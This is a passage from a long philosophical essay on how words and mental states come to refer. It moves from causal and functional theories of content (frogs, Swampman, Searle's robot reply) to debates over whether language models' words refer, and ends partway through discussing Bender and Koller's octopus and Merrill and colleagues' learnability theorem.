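When people find that some shiny yellow stuff is fool's gold, they conclude that it never was gold, not that there are two kinds of gold. The way people treat such words conflicts with one reply to the Twin Earth story, which is that in 1750 "water" applied to any clear, drinkable liquid found in rivers, so both women used the word correctly of both liquids. Harnad takes up Kripke's example of fool's gold and accepts that "gold" would still be the right word even if every sample so far had been fool's gold, since people could go on to discover the real thing.

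The Twin Earth story is evidence about words like "water" and "gold", whose users let the actual nature of the substance determine what the word applies to. It does not show that the meaning of every word depends on the speaker's surroundings. The two women mean the same by "and", for example.

### Flies, bees and the problem of error

*Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), by the American philosopher Fred Dretske, explains content in terms of information. On his account, a signal carries the information that something is the case if the probability that it is the case is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. Where only fire produces smoke, smoke carries the information that there is a fire, whether or not anyone sees it. Information in this sense exists in the world independently of any interpreter, so it looked like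 a promising basis for original intentionality.

But information in this strict sense can't be false. If the probability of fire given smoke is 1, there is never smoke without fire. Beliefs can be false, so having a belief can't simply be a matter of carrying information.

The standard example of the difficulty is a frog. Suppose a state of its nervous system makes it snap its tongue at passing flies, and that flies cause 90% of the state's occurrences and bees cause the other 10%. The probability of a fly, given the state, is then 0.9, so the state doesn't carry the information that there is a fly. The probability of a fly or a bee is 1, so the state does carry that information. On this theory the state means "fly or bee", and a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake.

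Lowering the standard from 1 to 0.9 doesn't help. The state would then count as carrying the information that there is a fly, but "fly or bee" would still pass the test, with a higher score. Anything that ever caused the state could be added to its meaning in this way, and the frog could never be wrong. Millière and Buckner distinguish a representation from a mere effect by its capacity for error.

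Fodor proposed that mistaken uses of a word depend on correct uses, but not the reverse. Suppose a man sometimes says "dog" when he sees a coyote at dusk. If dogs stopped causing him to say "dog", coyotes would stop too. But if he learned to recognise coyotes, dogs would still cause him to say it. On Fodor's account, this is why "dog" means dog and not "dog or coyote".

This gives the right answer for the man, but it is harder to say why the dependence runs that way. The natural explanation is that he says "dog" because he takes the coyote for a dog, but this relies on the notion of meaning that Fodor wanted to explain. The proposal also doesn't show that the frog's state is about flies. If flies and bees cause that state because both are small, dark and moving, the two causal links depend equally on that fact, and neither depends on the other. Fodor accepted that the frog's state is about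 small dark things in general.

Number words raise a different difficulty. The number 5 doesn't cause anything, so no causal chain connects it with the numeral. People can refer to 10<sup>1000</sup> even though nobody has seen a group of that many things, so a causal theorist can't explain every number word by saying that children learn "five" from groups of five things. More plausibly, number words get much of their meaning from the rules for counting and calculating, as "and" does from rules of inference. Causal theories are most convincing for words that stand for things we can come across.

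### What a state is supposed to do

Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, approached error through biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals with hearts survived and reproduced. The function sets a standard that a particular heart can fail to meet. A function also doesn't have to be performed often. Most sperm never reach an egg, but reaching one is still their function.

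The frog's state has a function in the same sense. It made earlier frogs snap, and snapping fed them when a fly was there. On Millikan's approach, what the state represents depends on what had to be in front of those frogs for snapping to feed them. A bee doesn't meet that condition, so a frog that snaps at one is in error, even if most of the things it meets are bees.

It is less clear exactly what the state represents. Frogs also snap at lead pellets, and the four readings below differ on whether the state misrepresents the pellets.

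| If the state means | A fly is there | A bee is there | A lead pellet is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fly" | right | wrong | wrong |
| "fly or bee" | right | right | wrong |
| "food" | right | right only if the frog can eat bees | wrong |
| "small dark moving thing" | right | right | right |

Function rules out "fly or bee" if bees never did the frog's ancestors any good. Choosing among "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing" is harder. Millikan looked at what the frog needs from the state, which favours something like "food". Karen Neander, who defended a rival functional theory, looked at what the detector evolved to respond to, which favours "small dark moving thing". Fodor thought that natural selection could not decide the matter, since flies, food and small dark moving things nearly always occurred together in the frog's pond.

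I think this is less damaging than it looks. Every reading in the table concerns something in front of the frog at that moment, so the remaining uncertainty is unlike that of Putnam's permutations, under which a cat's name could refer to a cherry. The state could also be wrong on every reading, for example if pressure on the eye caused it when nothing was there. Frogs may not have any state as precise as our word "fly".

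A more serious objection is that functions of this kind depend on history. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and the molecules happen to form an exact copy of you. The copy, called Swampman, walks home and talks to your family as you would, but he has no history of evolution or learning, so on this theory his states have no functions and mean nothing. Many people find that incredible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske accepted this conclusion, and his view makes Swampman's states resemble counterfeit money, which may look perfect but has the wrong origin. Dretske also thought that most machines lack the right history, and agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add. But he counted learning as a source of content along with evolution, so a machine that learns could in principle acquire content.

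### Three conditions on representation

These theories differ in detail, but together they suggest three conditions an internal state must meet to represent something. Millière and Buckner present information and use as the main conditions that naturalistic theories have converged on, and error as a further requirement.

1. **Information.** The state must reliably carry information about the thing. A fly in view reliably produces the frog's state.
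2. **Use.** That information must guide what the system does, so that changing the state would change the behaviour to match. The state makes the frog snap where the fly is.
3. **A standard of correctness.** Something must determine when the state is right and when it is wrong. On functional theories, this is what evolution, learning or a designer made the state for.

Smoke on a hillside carries information about fire, but the hillside doesn't use it. A state can also affect behaviour without having a standard of correctness. Hot weather makes people sweat, which cools them, but we wouldn't normally call sweat true or false. In artificial networks, researchers can test by experiment whether a state carries information and whether the network uses it, but the standard of correctness has to come from a theory of function.

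These conditions are demanding, but a state can meet them without belief or understanding. Searle ridiculed the computer scientist John McCarthy for writing that machines as simple as thermostats have beliefs, and asked what it would take for a hunk of metal on the wall to have a nervous or dogmatic belief. He was right that a thermostat has neither. But it contains a metal strip that bends with the temperature and switches the heating on, and the strip gives a false reading if someone puts a lamp beside it. The reading is false because people designed the strip to track the room's temperature, so its intentionality is derived in Searle's sense. Nobody designed a frog's state, and its standard of correctness doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. If functional theories are right, the frog's state is a modest case of original intentionality that requires neither language nor, perhaps, consciousness.

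### The robot reply

In 1980, Searle discussed a proposal to give a computer these connections. He called it the robot reply and attributed it to people at Yale. The computer would control a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that the robot could move about, hammer nails and eat. According to the reply, such a robot would have genuine understanding, unlike Schank's program. It could learn what hamburgers are much as a child does, by seeing them and picking them up.

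Searle first says that this reply gives up strong AI, because it adds causal relations with the outside world to the program. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this. He still only matches shapes by following rules in English. He concludes that neither he nor the robot has any relevant intentional states. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) sums up his answer as the claim that cameras and microphones supply "just more Chinese".

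In his 1980 reply to Searle, Fodor agreed that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having its beliefs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But he thought a computer might have beliefs about the world if it had the right causal connections with it, and that a connection running through a man in the robot's head is not one of them. Fodor objected that Searle had shown at most that this one strange connection doesn't work, and had inferred from it that none does.

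Fodor admitted that nobody knows which causal connections with the world give symbols their meaning, so his answer is incomplete. It also isn't obvious why a man who reliably carries out the rules should break the connection. Fodor later argued that the room does not run the program at all, because a man comes between one symbol and the next. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of the criticisms he had received, and it does seem odd to say that someone who carries out every step of a program is not running it.

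A defender of the robot can argue that the man's ignorance is irrelevant without claiming that he breaks the causal link between symbols and the world. On a causal theory, a symbol can refer to hamburgers because hamburgers cause it and it guides the robot's hand towards them, whether or not anyone knows this. In the original story Searle could answer that the man might memorise the whole system, but here he can't, because the system now includes a camera, a pair of arms and the hamburgers themselves. If the robot smashed up Tokyo, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we wouldn't hold the man responsible, since he neither saw the city nor meant to harm it. So if the robot does see or intend anything, we shouldn't expect to find that in the man's mind.

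The philosopher Tim Crane adds that if the man memorised the rules and then acted among Chinese people, he would probably soon work out what the symbols meant. This is plausible, but the man would be relying on his own eyes and intelligence, so it doesn't show how a robot could learn Chinese.

Harnad defends a version of the robot reply but claims less for it than Searle's other opponents do. He proposes a stricter test than conversation, in which a machine must also recognise, handle and describe the things its words stand for. He holds that the meanings of a passing machine's symbols would be its own, but that it might still lack subjective meaning, the experience of meaning something. In later work he has argued that even a robot whose symbols were connected to the world in this way would lack feeling.

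### Whether nerve signals are only more symbols

Searle's answer seems to prove too much. The eye sends the brain electrical pulses along the optic nerve, which are much the same kind of event as the pulses from the ear. If we gave the man in the room a printed record of the pulses in someone's optic nerve, he would understand it no better than he understands the Chinese symbols. By Searle's reasoning about the camera, the senses would also give the brain just more symbols. But people do know what "hamburger" means, so either this reasoning is wrong or the nerve differs from the camera in some relevant way.

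Searle thinks nerve signals are not symbols in the relevant sense, because they work through their chemistry and physics, which a printed record of them leaves out. He discusses a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, and imagines the man carrying it out by opening and closing valves in an enormous system of water pipes. He says neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because understanding depends on the actual properties of the brain, not on "the formal shadow cast by the sequence of synapses."

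This position is consistent, but it changes the argument. A camera's signals are also physical, and their voltages affect a computer's circuits whatever anyone calls them. If nerve signals are exempt because they are physical causes, so are camera signals. Searle must then say that brains have some further causal power that computers lack, and he doesn't say what it is. He treats the question of which materials have this power as empirical, and allows that Martians made of different stuff might have it. His argument then depends on this unidentified power rather than on the claim that sensor data are only more symbols.

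Searle has a better reply if the question is about strong AI. Defenders of the robot reply say that the camera makes the difference, so they concede that the program alone is not enough. But this doesn't show that a programmed computer can't mean anything, because a computer connected to a camera is still a computer.

Searle also considered a robot with a simulated brain whose behaviour nobody could distinguish from a person's. He agreed that we would find it irresistible to credit this robot with intentionality, but only until we learned that it ran on a formal program. Changing our minds then would be right if the program gave us a complete explanation of the robot's behaviour that didn't mention what its states were about. But we could also explain a person's movements by tracing nerve signals, and we don't conclude from this that she has no thoughts.

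### Robots outside the thought experiment

The robot discussed in 1980 was imaginary, but AI models now control real ones. In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported on a humanoid robot running its models, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported on general-purpose language models controlling a simulated humanoid.

It is therefore reasonable to ask whether such systems meet the three conditions, but success at a task isn't enough to show that they do. For a robot that packs car parts, we would look for an internal state that varies with a part's position, check whether altering that state sends the hand to the wrong place, and find out whether training preserved the state because it tracked the part. A robot might pack parts correctly without any such state if the parts always arrived in the same position.

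The simulated humanoid is closer to Putnam's brain in a vat. When it picks up a simulated box, events in a computer cause the model's internal states, and no real box is involved. On a causal theory, any state that the model acquired purely by moving things around in the simulation would be about simulated boxes. But the model learned the word "box" from text by people who had handled real boxes, not from the simulation, and it may be able to inherit the word's reference from them, as children do with names they learn from adults.

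## Whether a language model's words refer

Most people who talk about Napoleon never met him, and neither did anyone who taught them his name. The name still refers to him when they use it, so people must be able to pass reference on to one another. A language model learns from text by people whose words refer, and its words may get their reference in the same way. Whether the model understands those words is a different question, since a photocopy of a biography of Napoleon is about Napoleon even though the photocopier understands nothing.

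### Names and chains of speakers

In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Kripke described how people pass reference on. Someone first names a thing, in an act he compared to a baptism. Others learn the name from those who were there and teach it to more people. A speaker centuries later refers to the original bearer because a chain of uses connects her to that first naming, even if she knows nothing about the chain.

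Kripke opposed the view that a name refers to whatever fits the speaker's beliefs about its bearer. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) gives a counterexample to that view. Luke, a logic student, has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, and it is mistaken: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He then texts a friend that Peano proved this. Gödel is the only person who fits Luke's belief, so on that view Luke's "Peano" refers to Gödel and Luke's message is true. But the message is plainly a false claim about Peano.

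A defender of the rival view could say that Luke also believes Peano was the man known as "Peano" in his own day. Mandelkern and Linzen answer by changing the story so that both men were called "Georg Kreisel" during their lives and acquired their present names later. Luke's belief is then false of both men, yet his word still refers to Peano.

People can also refer to things they know almost nothing about. In one of Putnam's examples, a speaker knows that elms and beeches are trees but can't tell them apart. If she points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has made a mistake, so her word "beech" must already refer to beeches. Putnam explains this by saying that ordinary speakers defer to people who do know the difference.

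### From Luke to language models

The usual argument that a model's words can't refer is that the model receives only strings of symbols, and a string's form doesn't determine what it refers to. Putnam's permutations show that the second premise is true. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings in a model's training text have histories. People wrote "Peano" in those texts because of a chain of uses that goes back to Peano, and the chain exists whether or not the model has access to it. Luke, who got the name from a string of symbols in an article, had no access to it either.

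A word's history of use matters because the same shapes can appear without it. Suppose ants crawling over sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". We wouldn't say the ants were wrong about Peano, because nothing connects their tracks to him. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that we should ask whether a model, like Luke and unlike the ants, belongs to a community of speakers whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. They think a model's seemingly ordinary conversation is some evidence that it does, but they leave the question open.

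They also imagine a man called Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and lets him reply using his brainwaves. Izzy gradually learns to send sensible messages, including "Get me out of here!" and the false sentence about Peano. Most people would say that he has joined our community of speakers and refers to Peano. If so, isolation from everything but text doesn't prevent reference. But a critic can say that Izzy refers because he has a human mind and desires, such as the desire to get out, so the case doesn't show that a model refers too.

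### Does a speaker have to intend it?

A causal chain from a thing to a name is not quite enough to make the name refer to that thing. Suppose a woman hears about Napoleon and gives his name to her cat. Her use of "Napoleon" traces back to the emperor, but when she says "Napoleon is hungry" she means the cat. Kripke therefore added a condition. As Millière and Buckner report it, a speaker who picks up a name from someone else must intend it to refer to whatever that person used it for. The cat's owner doesn't meet this condition, because she intends the name to refer to her cat.

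According to Millière and Buckner, the philosopher Gary Ostertag bases a challenge on this condition, because it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. The strength of the challenge depends on how much an intention requires. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that if speakers had to think explicitly about their community and its use of a name, small children could not refer to anyone. They find it more plausible that a speaker needs only the kind of implicit intention we credit to children, an intention to go along with her community's use. Luke has such an intention, unlike the ants. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have one, since someone might argue that intending requires consciousness or goals of one's own.

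The philosopher Steffen Koch answers Ostertag's challenge by arguing that a language model's design can take the place of the intention Kripke required. As Millière and Buckner explain it, Kripke's condition was meant to ensure that later uses of a name continue earlier ones. Engineers build a language model to reproduce the patterns of its training text, so its design already ensures this. Koch makes the claim for proper names and for words like "water" that stand for natural kinds.

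This works well for the ordinary case, but people also write about cats called Napoleon, and a model will too if a user asks for a story about one. The model is designed to reproduce patterns, which covers both uses. We therefore need to know which earlier uses a particular "Napoleon" continues, and we can't learn that from the general fact that the model continues earlier uses.

Jessica Pepp drops the requirement altogether. She argues that mechanical repetition can be enough to borrow a name's reference, citing cases of involuntary reference and what children can do. If someone mutters a colleague's name in her sleep, she intends nothing, but the name still seems to refer to her colleague.

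Pepp's view needs another way to handle the cat example. A natural suggestion is that repeating a name continues the old chain by default, and only starting a new one, as the cat's owner did, requires an intention. If so, models can borrow names without intending anything, and the hard cases are those in which a model gives something a new name.

### Books, photocopiers and new sentences

The psychologist Alison Gopnik describes language models as a "cultural technology", like a library or a printing press, rather than as agents. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this view bibliotechnism in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* and ask whether it can explain why a model's output seems meaningful. They distinguish two ways for written words to have meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", her word has basic reference, which by definition only something with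 beliefs, desires and intentions can produce. The same word in a printed copy has derivative reference, because a causal chain connects it with what she wrote. The word would still have derivative reference if a page fell into a faulty photocopier and was copied by accident.

Unlike photocopiers, however, language models compose sentences. Lederman and Mahowald approach this difficulty by comparing devices that depart from copying in different ways.

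| Device | Do its single words refer? | Do its new sentences mean anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Photocopier | Yes | It produces none |
| Program that copies out words one at a time, at random, from a pile of books | Yes | No |
| Program that chooses each word by looking at the one or two before it | Yes | Probably not, if they are long |
| Program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name | Yes | Yes |
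| Language model | Yes | Yes, if making sense is something it carries over from its training text |

The random program may one day print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but only by chance. Lederman and Mahowald compare the result to sand the wind has blown into the shape of a sentence. The program that replaces names might turn that sentence into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false, and possibly nobody has ever thought it, but it means something because the program reliably keeps the structure of the original sentence.

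Replacing words in a sentence can preserve its grammar but leave it meaningless, as in "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". Lederman and Mahowald therefore propose that intelligibility holds the words of a new sentence together. As a rough test, if a model's training text had been gibberish, the model presumably would not write intelligible text, so its sentences make sense because the training text did. They conclude that a model's new sentences can be meaningful even if the model has no beliefs, desires or intentions, and note that their account doesn't require it to understand anything.

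This account is weakest in its idea that a model copies its words. The random program takes its "Paris" from a particular page, where some author was writing about a particular city. A trained network's "Paris" doesn't come from a single page, because its weights reflect an enormous number of uses of the word, most about the French capital but some about the town in Texas. That the model got the word from people therefore doesn't settle which place it refers to on a given occasion.

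Emma Borg reaches a similar conclusion without relying on this copying. According to Millière and Buckner, she holds that a model's words have their public-language meanings because the model's use defers to the linguistic community. On her view, the model still lacks the "original intentionality" that agency and conscious understanding require. Its sentences would then be meaningful in roughly the way a printed sign is, and a reader could be wrong about what one means.

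### Names that a model makes up

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the view they have defended. They asked ChatGPT to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give true facts under the new name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet on behalf of the third estate, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died on the scaffold when the Terror ended. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But presumably nobody had ever used it for him, so there is no chain of earlier uses from which it could inherit its reference. In a second task, the model drew a new picture out of keyboard characters and named its parts, which didn't exist until the model made them.

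If models are only a cultural technology, the reference of these names must come from some human being. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **The people who ranked the model's answers in training.** Models without this training seem able to do the task too, or nearly as well.
- **The model's creators.** The maker of a thermometer intends every reading to stand for a temperature, including readings nobody has thought of. But if another team built an identical model only to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd to say that its words meant nothing.
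- **The user.** The user may intend the name to stand for whoever the text describes. But suppose a random process happened to produce the same request. Lederman and Mahowald think that the name would still refer to Robespierre.
- **The reader.** They find this the most promising candidate, but a reader can make equally good sense of a sentence the wind has written in the sand.

Their reply about the user is weaker than it looks. On their own account, a randomly generated request isn't really a sentence, so nobody has asked the model for a name. This makes it less clear that the name in the model's answer refers to anyone.

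Lederman and Mahowald favour a more radical explanation, that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. They rely on interpretationism, a view associated with Dennett and Donald Davidson, on which a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if crediting it with them explains its behaviour well. On this view, an apple doesn't want to reach the ground, because gravity explains its fall just as simply and predicts more. But if we suppose that the model means Robespierre, we can predict how it will answer many further questions about Marion Starlight, and nobody has an equally simple account of those answers in terms of the model's weights. They argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should count these cases as some evidence that models have intentions, though they don't claim to have shown that the view is true.

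The details of the example help their case. Sieyès, who outlived the Revolution, wrote the famous pamphlet on the third estate, so the description contains an error. It also fits Saint-Just about as well as Robespierre, since both sat on the Committee of Public Safety and went to the guillotine on the same day. Luke could refer to Peano despite his error because a chain of speakers fixed whom he was talking about, but there is no chain here. If the name refers to Robespierre rather than Saint-Just, the reason must lie in the user, the reader or the model. The alternative is that the name, like an unfinished riddle, doesn't refer to anyone in particular.

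Millière and Buckner report a less demanding explanation from Pepp, who suggests that a model might have a simple capacity to have a particular object in mind, which doesn't require beliefs or intentions. This would be enough to explain reference to the picture, whose parts are in the text that the model is processing. It is harder to see how a model could have Robespierre in mind unless something inside it is already about him.

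### Rows of numbers

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a language model's words refer, and call this the vector grounding problem. It extends Harnad's question about how symbols get their meaning to vectors, the rows of numbers with which a language model computes. They answer with a functional theory of content, on which a state represents a thing only if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection, such as training, has preserved the state because it carries that information.

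They argue that text meets the first condition indirectly. What people write depends partly on how the world is, so the states a model acquires from text can carry information about the world. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, and our thoughts about it also depend on a long chain of other people's reports.

The second condition is harder to meet, because the first stage of training rewards a model only for predicting the next piece of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on the later stage, which works as follows:

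1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. People rank the answers by standards that usually include truthfulness.
3. A second network learns to predict these rankings.
4. Further training adjusts the model's weights so that its answers score highly with the second network.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France. "Paris" ranks above "Lyon" because of a fact about France, not about text. If an internal state helps the model give the true answer, this training tends to preserve the state for that reason. The state then has the function of carrying information about France, and it misrepresents France if it leads the model to answer "Lyon". They add, more tentatively, that text prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains such as board games. In their view, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient, because what matters is what training selected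 a state for.

Lederman and Mahowald object that models produce apparently meaningful text before anyone has ranked their answers. This is a good objection if the ranking is supposed to explain why a model's words refer. But words might inherit reference from a community, as the words in a photocopy do, even if the states that produce them have no function connected with the world.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* objects to the argument about selection itself, on the grounds that this training directs a model's states towards human beliefs and not the world. People can only reward answers they think are true. If everyone who ranked the answers believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would reinforce "Sydney". So perhaps the function of the model's state is to track what people believe about Australia.

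This resembles the dispute over whether a frog's state is about flies or about small dark things, and the history of selection may again be too coarse to settle it. Still, Coelho Mollo and Millière reasonably reply that a child learns the word "dog" from adults who can correct her only according to their own beliefs, yet nobody concludes that she is talking about those beliefs. Companies also train models on tasks in which a program checks the result, such as writing code that has to pass a test. Whether the code passes doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, but this supports only a function connected with code.

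Even if this argument succeeds, it doesn't show that models understand anything, as Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the objection that the result then has no clear use. One answer is that some errors would be the model's own, because a state that represents France wrongly is wrong however a user reads the answer.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model's states may be about things people have no concept of, since its training differs so much from human learning. The model's word "dog" might then refer to dogs, because the word belongs to English, even though the state behind it tracks something slightly different.

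### Is inherited reference enough?

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models bypass the grounding problem without solving it. People connect words with things by perceiving them, by acting on them, and by making claims for which others can hold them responsible. If Alice writes "Paris is the capital of France", she may have to defend it. They argue that a model learns only that people say this. It rearranges quoted sentences without using one to make a claim, and its human readers interpret the result. They accept that a model inherits the structure people have given to text, but deny that inheriting this structure amounts to possessing it.

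Floridi and colleagues present their view in the notation of category theory, a branch of mathematics that represents processes as arrows between collections. An arrow representing experience runs from people to the world, but no arrow runs from the model to the world. The diagram makes their view clear but can't support it, because they chose which arrows to draw. They also treat interpreting a model's output as a step that users perform, which assumes that the output has no meaning until someone reads it.

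Floridi and colleagues allow that people who have never been to Paris can be connected with the city by reading documents that others wrote. A model is also connected with Paris through documents. They can answer that a human reader has seen other cities, which surely helps her understand what she reads. But the documents, not the other cities, connect her word with Paris in particular.

Floridi and colleagues direct the same argument at Coelho Mollo and Millière, saying that any reference a model achieves is derivative and depends on text that people have already grounded. But Borg holds that a model's words have meaning without original intentionality, and Lederman and Mahowald hold that most of a model's output has derivative reference. So Floridi and colleagues are closer to their opponents on whether the words refer than they seem. Their points about experience and responsibility are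 better reasons to doubt that a model understands or asserts what it prints than to doubt that its words refer.

*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio 2026) places meaning even more firmly with the audience. On this account, words have no meaning on their own and acquire it when people interpret and assess them. But a word's meaning can't depend on each individual reader. A reader who confused the two mathematicians and took a model's sentence about Peano to be about Gödel would be misreading it, and the sentence would still be about Peano. Fenoglio can say that shared practice makes this a misreading, which brings the view close to Borg's.

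Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models inherit reference but thinks a chain from a word to a thing is too thin an account of it. We can't inspect other people's thoughts when they say "Paris", so we judge that they mean the city by how they use the word, including the distinctions they draw, the corrections they accept and how they continue the conversation. Rhee calls this whole pattern a referential profile. People's profiles also involve perception and memory, while a model has a numerical version extracted from text in training. Rhee concludes that a model may have a derivative form of reference without human understanding.

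Luke's case is a problem for this proposal if it is meant to explain what makes a name refer. He knows one false thing about Peano and could hardly draw a distinction or accept a correction, but he still refers to Peano. Profiles are more useful for a problem that chains leave open, how to tell which chain a word belongs to when several people or places share a name. Rhee notes that models can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. If a model has been describing a small Texan town and then mentions "Paris", the word refers to the town because of how the model is using it in that conversation. If the model mixed the two places up, it would be unclear which one it was talking about.

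## What text alone can teach about meaning in principle

A language model's words may refer to things because people used the same words to refer to them, even if the model has learned nothing about those things. Whether it could learn about them from text is a separate question, which several researchers have tried to answer for any learner. They ask what a learner could work out about meaning if it had unlimited text and made the best possible use of it.

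### The company words keep

Most methods of learning about words from text rely on the idea that a word's neighbours carry information about its meaning. The linguist Zellig Harris set out a version of this idea, now called the distributional hypothesis, in 1954. J. R. Firth gave it a slogan three years later: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Suppose we count how often three words appear near three others in a small collection of text, with these invented results:

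| | near "eat" | near "tree" | near "hammer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| coconut | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| mango | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| nail | 0 | 1 | 8 |

A standard measure of similarity between rows gives 1 if the rows have the same proportions and 0 if the words share no neighbours. Here it gives 0.97 for "coconut" and "mango", 0.25 for "coconut" and "nail", and 0.08 for "mango" and "nail". A learner that had never come across a fruit could conclude that "coconut" and "mango" belong together. Language models are trained to predict the next token rather than to count neighbours in this way, but that training rewards picking up the same kind of pattern.

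Like the distances on the graph of animals, these counts show which words are alike but not what any of them is about. In *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020), the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy concluded that models trained on text matched people's judgements of word similarity fairly well, but that the models' words were too weakly connected to the desires, goals and beliefs that people express.

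People can learn a lot through language about things they have never perceived. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites research on people born blind, who learn from language what animals look like. Their knowledge agrees with that of sighted people on most points, though less on colour. But a blind person who has touched a dog and knows how big it is can connect descriptions of dogs to that knowledge, while a learner that has only strings has nothing to connect them to.

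### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that no system trained only on the form of language could learn its meaning. By form they mean anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that speakers use them to convey, and understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. For example, if someone says "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon for the camera", the listener has to work out that the speaker posed with a hand inside a coat. Bender and Koller distinguish communicative intent from standing meaning, which an expression keeps in every context, but hold that standing meaning also connects language with things outside it.

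In their main thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is very good at statistics taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it repeats B's frequent reply to similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail at this point. They gave a similar request to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

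They add two narrower cases:

- A model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, but never sees what any program does. We then ask it to run one.
- A model trains on English text and, separately, on a large pile of photographs with nothing to connect the two. We then show it a photograph and ask how many of the dogs are jumping.

Bender and Koller explain each failure the same way. They say that meaning relates expressions to something else, that the training data contain only the expressions, and that adding more text makes no difference.

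Bender and Koller's octopus story proves less than it seems to. People's intents affect what they write, so text may carry information about intents, as tree rings do about rainfall. Bender and Koller can reply that scientists who study tree rings already know how rain affects growth, whereas the octopus knows nothing about how intents produce words. That is a good reply, but it changes the question. The question is now whether strings can narrow down the possible meanings for a learner that starts without such knowledge, and the story doesn't settle that.

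The bear is a poor test of the octopus's understanding. An octopus that had also intercepted a survival manual could tell A not to run, and this would help her whether or not the octopus knew what a bear was. Current chatbots give sensible answers to requests like A's, and although companies also train them on human feedback, what they know about bears comes mostly from text. A finite set of rules can cover endlessly many new cases, as the single rule of the pq-system does, so an octopus without understanding would not have to memorise infinitely many responses, as Bender and Koller thought it would because people always have new things to say. The prediction that models trained on form would fail in conversation has held up poorly, but this doesn't refute the claim that they would not know what "bear" refers to.

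Bender and Koller also cite evidence about children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and babies picked up the sounds of Mandarin from a person in the room but not from recordings. Television has pictures, so these children lacked interaction, not just a view of what people were talking about. But language models learn grammar without any interaction, which suggests that limits on how children learn don't carry over to machines.

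According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the dispute began in 2018 with a blog post and a long argument on Twitter. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Christopher Potts and colleagues wrote that they knew of no definitive reason to think that foundation models could never understand language. In a 2022 survey, language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

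### Learning from what people say is equal

Java code is not quite pure form, because programmers write tests into it. In Python, a similar language, the line `x = 3; assert x == 3` stops the program unless x equals 3. Programmers mostly assert things they expect to be true, so a learner might use their assertions to work out what the rest of the code means. Bender and Koller answered that a learner able to recognise and interpret such tests would already have partial grounding.

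Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much a learner could get from unlimited assertions. One of their examples is a language of whole numbers and the plus sign, with expressions like `2+6`. The learner may pick any two expressions and any surrounding text, and is always told correctly whether the expressions have the same value there. It emulates the language if it can represent every expression well enough that someone given the representations of any two expressions and the surrounding text can tell, without asking more questions, whether the expressions have the same value there.

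In this language `2+6` has the value 8 wherever it may occur. Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if each of its expressions has one value in every context that allows it, and their first theorem is that a learner can emulate any such language. To do so, it goes through a list of all possible strings, with shorter ones first:

1. To represent `2+6`, the learner asks whether it equals `0`, then `1`, and so on. The first yes comes at `8`, the ninth string on the list, so it represents `2+6` by 9.
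2. The search for `5+3` also stops at `8`, so this expression gets 9 too.
3. The search for `7+4` passes all eleven one-symbol strings (the ten digits and the plus sign) and then `00`, `01` and so on. It stops at `11`, the twenty-fourth string, as does the search for `9+2`.

Each search must end, because every expression is on the list and equals itself. Two expressions have the same value exactly when they get the same number.

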